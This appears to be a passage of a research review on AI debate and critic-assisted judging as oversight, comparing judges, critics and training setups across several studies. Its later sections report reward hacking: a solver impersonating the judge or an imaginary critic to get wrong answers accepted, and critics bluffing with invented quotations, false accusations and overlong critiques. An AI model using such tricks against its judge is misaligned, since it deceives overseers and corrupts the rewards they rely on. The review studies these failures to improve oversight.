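The three judges that benefited had critics 12 to 20 points better than themselves, and with the critic's help they scored almost exactly the same as the critic. The other two judges had little or nothing to gain from their critics.

If the critic determines the judge's final score, a stronger judge should gain less from the same debates. The researchers tested this by showing transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a judge with 122 billion parameters instead of 35 billion. The larger judge scored 0.80 when it saw only the answer, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one, but its score with the critic's first message was still 0.85. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. In this case, a larger capability gap made debate more useful but did not improve the final verdicts.

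Extra text without a critic didn't have the same effect. When the larger Qwen pairing used two independent consultants instead of one, the judge's score rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. With the smaller pairing, the score fell by almost 6 points.

Rebuttals made little difference. The three judges that benefited gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, so these results provide little evidence about Irving and colleagues' claim that a false argument breaks down under continued questioning.

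The judge may also simply be adopting the critic's verdict. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues report similar drops for the other two pairings for which they give this comparison. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, so recall would probably drop somewhat even if the judge didn't copy the critic, but the researchers concede that their judges may mostly be "rubber stamping".

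That would weaken the case for a separate judge, because a developer could get about the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly. The critic is also a copy of the policy, so any mistake they share could pass straight into the reward.

Most of the critics' errors were missed flaws. Depending on the pairing, 7% to 20% of all answers were wrong but endorsed by the critic. Such endorsements can mislead a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers when it saw the critic's first message than when it saw only the answer, but it also accepted 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

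Invented objections to right answers were rare on the logic puzzles (less than 2% of all answers) and more common on code (3% to 11%). The researchers suggest that a false rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can easily convince a judge that doesn't run the program.

### Whether the judge checks the critic's claims

The other proposed condition is that the judge must test the critic's claims instead of summarising them. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input, or had only restated what the debaters wrote. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

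| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Answer and critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The fall from 82% to 31% suggests that gpt-oss-20b could check programs but often stopped checking them once a critic gave an opinion. A judge may therefore fail to use a critic's help because it defers to the critic, as well as because it lacks skill.

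One programming problem is an example of successful checking. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root, with n nodes and a required total s. Each node's branch consists of that node and every node below it, and the total is the sum of the sizes of all n branches. The policy's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n or above a correct upper limit.

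The lower limit was too low. Every node except the root counts at least twice, once in its own branch and once in the root's, so the smallest possible total is

1 + 2 × (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

A tree reaches this minimum when all the nodes except the root are direct children of the root. With three nodes, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. A total of 3 is therefore impossible with three nodes, but the program accepted a request for it.

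Without the critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, all of which worked, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived the limit, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The critic had reduced a question about the whole program to a sum of three numbers, so the judge didn't need to be good at competitive programming, as Elasky and colleagues stress.

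Their example of failure is less clear. The task was to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that no path of unit steps leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away. For n = 0, the answer is 1, because blocking the origin is enough. According to Elasky and colleagues, the policy's program printed 4 in this case and the critic correctly objected, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case for n = 0 that the program didn't contain.

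The researchers' full published transcript doesn't match this account. The program has a special case for n = 0 and correctly prints 1. The critic had misread the code as printing 4 × n, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The program was still wrong, but neither the critic nor the judge found the error. It multiplies 4 by the smallest power of two that is at least n, so it prints 16 for n = 4, when at least 20 points are needed. The judge missed this because it used the same formula to calculate the "expected" results in its table of checks.

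The example therefore shows a critic with no useful objection, not a judge that ignored a good one. It is also a reason to be cautious about the checking rates, since they depend on a model's labels for similar transcripts, which the researchers haven't yet compared with human labels.

The two conditions are also hard to separate in this study, because in the original five pairings both held for the three judges that benefited and both failed for the other two. Testing a judge that checks carefully but has a poor critic, or one that has an excellent critic but doesn't check, would show whether debate needs both.

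### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, using questions of fact. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

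Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. They argued only from what the model already knew. The judges were either non-experts recruited online or one of eight models, and they chose a statement before and after the debate. People made 507 decisions across five experiments, 92 of them in the main test of debate.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
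|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | not reported | not reported |
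| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | not reported | not reported |

Of these changes, only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell about as much after consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%) as after debate, so its problem wasn't specific to debate.

People began below 50% because the researchers chose a sample in which about half held a false belief about the general topic, and they designed the false statements to be plausible. A final accuracy of 57.6% from 92 decisions is too imprecise to rule out guessing. But 232 other people also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Across all 324, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the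 main test provides, although the gain is smaller.

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

### How much the starting point explains

The contrast Carro and colleagues draw between people and weaker models looks smaller in the last two columns of the table. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% and abandoned 1%, so it used the debates better than people did, but it had far fewer wrong answers to correct.

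If a group of people had started with 85 right answers out of 100 and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have abandoned 9 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. Their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%, a result similar to Claude Sonnet 4's. This estimate is rough because people who know a topic well may be harder to mislead about it.

To lower the models' starting accuracy, the researchers also instructed them to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. The five commercial judges' average accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but barely changed the other three models' accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain is close to the 10 points for the larger group of people. But the instructions may have made some models stick to an assigned opinion. When GPT-5.2 was told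 to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 17% to 6% after the debates.

A low starting point can't explain why the small open-weight judges got worse, since it gave them more room to improve than the commercial models had. Their main problem was that they favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge with this bias can't benefit much from a better argument that comes second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect in the version where the researchers tested for one.

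Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in capability to the debaters to learn much from them, and the open-weight models too weak to assess their arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern, because they benefited from debate even though the researchers consider the gap between people and the debaters among the largest in the study.

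The conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose fit people better. The debaters had a great deal of information that the readers lacked, so they could contribute something, and people may be able to weigh two short arguments even on a topic they know little about. On this reading, a judge's ability to assess arguments has to be above some threshold, but the overall capability gap between the judge and the debaters matters much less. A 4-billion-parameter model can fall below that threshold even if it answers more of the questions correctly than the people did at the start.

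The human result only partly tests this idea, because the study didn't record whether people checked anything. The questions also depended more on knowledge than on reasoning, so for people these debates resembled the ones about hidden texts, except that no program verified the evidence.

The rules may also have helped the honest side. Each debater had to stay consistent with a general claim about the topic. On the supersonic question, the false side's claim was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could answer by naming Concorde. A debater free to choose a smaller lie might have been harder to refute.

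## Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most of the debaters in the last two sections did not learn from the judge's verdicts. When training rewards debaters for winning, they adapt to the judge. They do more of whatever wins, whether that is finding good evidence or bluffing, so training can increase both honest argument and exploitation of the judge.

In the first clear success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, hadn't read. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants didn't raise it. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read two independent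 one-sided arguments together, so rebuttals contributed little. But this judge was more capable than the debaters and lacked only the text, so the result may not apply to a judge that reasons less well than the policy.

### One model as solver and critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one policy, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two roles on competition-style maths problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a short critique. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read both and decided whether the final answer was correct.

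The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. If r is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six acceptances out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rises with each rejection, even when the answer is correct.

For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it from the policy, and trains the policy on the different rewards they receive. The policy spends about half of its training in each role. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that, after training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

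The false positive rate can't track the judge properly in this game, because a critic succeeds by getting answers rejected. The researchers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which reflects both kinds of error. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)).

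A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The first two rows below use the invented example from the first section, in which a policy gets 40 of 100 answers right. The third row adds a critic that bluffs successfully.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 0.59 |
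| After the solver learns to persuade the judge | 36 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 0.13 |
| After the critic learns to persuade the judge | 12 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 0.26 |

In the third row, the false positive rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the judge now rejects most of the correct answers.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

When the judge graded the solver's answers without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose briefly and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. In a third version of the training, the rewards came from the answer key.

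| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak with a critic is higher than the peak without one. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also had only one run with the answer key, so the 45% is a rough estimate.

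The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But the comparison of how long accuracy lasted isn't quite fair. Training with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep training stable with two roles, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly, and a policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. If a quarter of the learning rate meant a quarter of the speed, a habit that appeared 30% of the way through training without a critic would not appear before the end of the run with one.

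Some evidence suggests that the critic did more than slow training. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level. When the researchers paired solvers with critics from slightly different points in training, neither role improved consistently after that stage. A comparison at equal KL divergence, the measure of change that Gao and colleagues used, would be a better test.

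The solver trained without a critic began adding commentary in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these answers was to a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and counted the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of letters left over from the first seven. The solver added that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge found the logic good, and the judge accepted the answer of 128.

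If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 may already be finished or may take any of k + 1 places in the order, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 sets of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704. The persuasion was crude, though the mathematical mistake was fairly subtle.

With a critic, the solver no longer impersonated anyone late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it calculated a minimum using a value that the variables could never produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the claim and rejected the answer.

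Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. Rewards from the answer key were much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, while rewards from the judge differed less. With only a fifth of the training problems, this gap widened a lot for the answer key but only slightly for the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn a general way of misleading its judge from fairly few problems.

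### A weaker judge and an extra turn

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the same policy but weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the standard one. A critic helped, but the weakened judge's MCC still fell much more than the standard judge's.

Giving the solver a rebuttal after the critique made up for much of the loss. The weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same solver accuracy as the standard judge without one. Its MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In early tests with the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help, probably because the critique had already kept the judge's performance stable.

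Weakening the judge also widened the capability gap, so the faster exploitation is consistent with the damage depending on either the judge's own capability or the gap. Only a crossed design like Wang's can separate these two hypotheses.

Adding a rebuttal turn reduced the damage considerably without changing the judge's ability or the policy's starting ability. The damage with a weak judge therefore depends partly on what the training procedure lets the judge read, a factor that neither hypothesis includes.

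The effect of a weak judge can also depend on the training setup. In a study of models resisting training, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that a critic made to underperform recovered more slowly with weaker judges, but that the choice of judge made little difference in full debate training.

### Critics that bluff

The rebuttal improved the verdicts without making the debates more honest. Critics facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and they used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal. Solvers who were given one also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge then paid more attention to the mathematics.

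Critics facing the standard judge behaved better, though they were not entirely honest. They often identified steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. They also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's verdicts but sometimes earned a partial reward.

The reward explains much of this. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward is 1 − r, so confirming a correct answer usually earns it very little. By late in training it rarely agreed with the solver. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

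Unlike Elasky and colleagues' judges, the judge therefore gets no evidence from whether a critic chooses to agree or disagree, and has to assess the content of each objection.

Critics also exploited length. In the main experiment, instructions and penalties limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Without a limit, critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, correct and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from. The researchers expect current models to exploit the judge in debate training unless something restricts them.

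The 150-word limit may be too short for explaining a subtle error. It also addresses only one effect of an imbalance in the game. The critic sees the solution before writing and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any attack the critic chooses.

The policy could recognise wrong answers better than it could convince the judge that they were wrong. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Elasky and colleagues think debate can help only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge, but even such a critic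 may fail to help a judge that is hard to persuade.

### How a solver can improve while critics mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which another group also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The result was less encouraging because, although the solver became more accurate, the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

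Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much the models had left to learn. The other group's policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, which came from the easier MATH dataset, and the judging had little room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the group limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the policy's gain in accuracy may then have come from learning to reason within that limit, which even a poor judge could reward. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, and updated all of the policy's parameters.

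The word limit may matter as much as any of these differences. Before Kenton and colleagues imposed one, their critics also learned to defeat the judge.

A solver can improve even when the judge is misled, provided the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues gave the same explanation for learning despite random errors. Suppose a bluffing critic reduces a judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for correct answers and from 30% to 10% for wrong ones. The solver loses most debates, but it keeps learning, though more slowly, because the difference between the two rates has fallen from 60 to 30 percentage points rather than to zero.

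The solver's tricks do more harm than the critic's bluffs because the solver can use them to raise the reward for particular wrong answers. The critic's bluffs hurt the solver's progress mainly when they erase the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, which seems to have happened when there were no word limits.

One of Kenton and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. They instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the solver by giving wrong answers on purpose. Training soon overrode the solver's instruction, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them. The judge performed worse than in debates with ordinary instructions, but the solver's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

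The bluffing critic would be less of a problem if the developer could discard it after training, but the critic and the solver share parameters. The solver's accuracy doesn't show whether a policy that learns to invent quotations as a critic becomes less honest in other situations.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same kind of debate without training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge was usually Qwen3.6 35B, which answered yes or no without reasoning. The researchers used the probability of "yes" as the judge's score, then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the highest-scoring of up to 20 solutions.

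They could do this without sampling more answers. If the judge ranks N solutions from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank k is

(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the solution the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. A similar formula lets the critic choose the critique that lowers the judge's score the most. The researchers can therefore strengthen the solver and the critic separately, though generating the debates cost about $500 per problem.

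The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of attempts, so the solver had room to improve.

| Task | Solver's accuracy after adding a critic | Solver's accuracy after also adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | higher | higher still |
| ARC-AGI puzzles | higher | higher still |
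| Lean proofs | higher | lower |

When the judge chose programming solutions without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy, as it did in training. Adding a critic prevented this. On programming and puzzles, debate still did better than a solver allowed the same number of extra tokens, so more reasoning by the solver didn't explain debate's gains. On Lean proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate.

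In a test on the programming problems, letting the judge reason noticeably raised accuracy only when there was no critic. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that extra turns help a weak judge more.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed overall accuracy, but results varied somewhat by problem. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selecting more damaging critiques reduced accuracy.

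One of the successful critiques was partly wrong. The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every node of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which matches the example in the problem. An ordinary critique tried several small cases, including two arms of length one, and concluded that the formula's answer of 6 was right. With this critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strongest critique used the same case to show that the formula fails, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

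But the critique gave the true value as 4, when it is 5. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge reached the right verdict without catching the critic's mistake. Rewarding the critic for such a verdict would reinforce both the useful choice of test case and the wrong calculation.

A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, because it made the scores less noisy. Choosing the harshest of several critiques added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

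These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a frozen critic was no better than no critic. They take that finding as evidence that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The difference between selection and training may explain the discrepancy. Selecting the best of 20 answers can make any particular answer at most 20 times as likely. If one answer in 10,000 contained an effective trick, at most one selected answer in 500 would contain it. Training has no such limit, and it made the impersonation habit, which had been rare or absent, nearly universal. A solver in training can also learn what a frozen critic misses, as it can with a frozen judge.

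The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The frozen critics in Kenton and colleagues' early runs were separate models, so they may also have differed from the trained critic in skill. A cleaner experiment would train the same solver twice, once against a frozen copy of its starting model and once against a critic that keeps learning, with the same learning rate and word limit both times.
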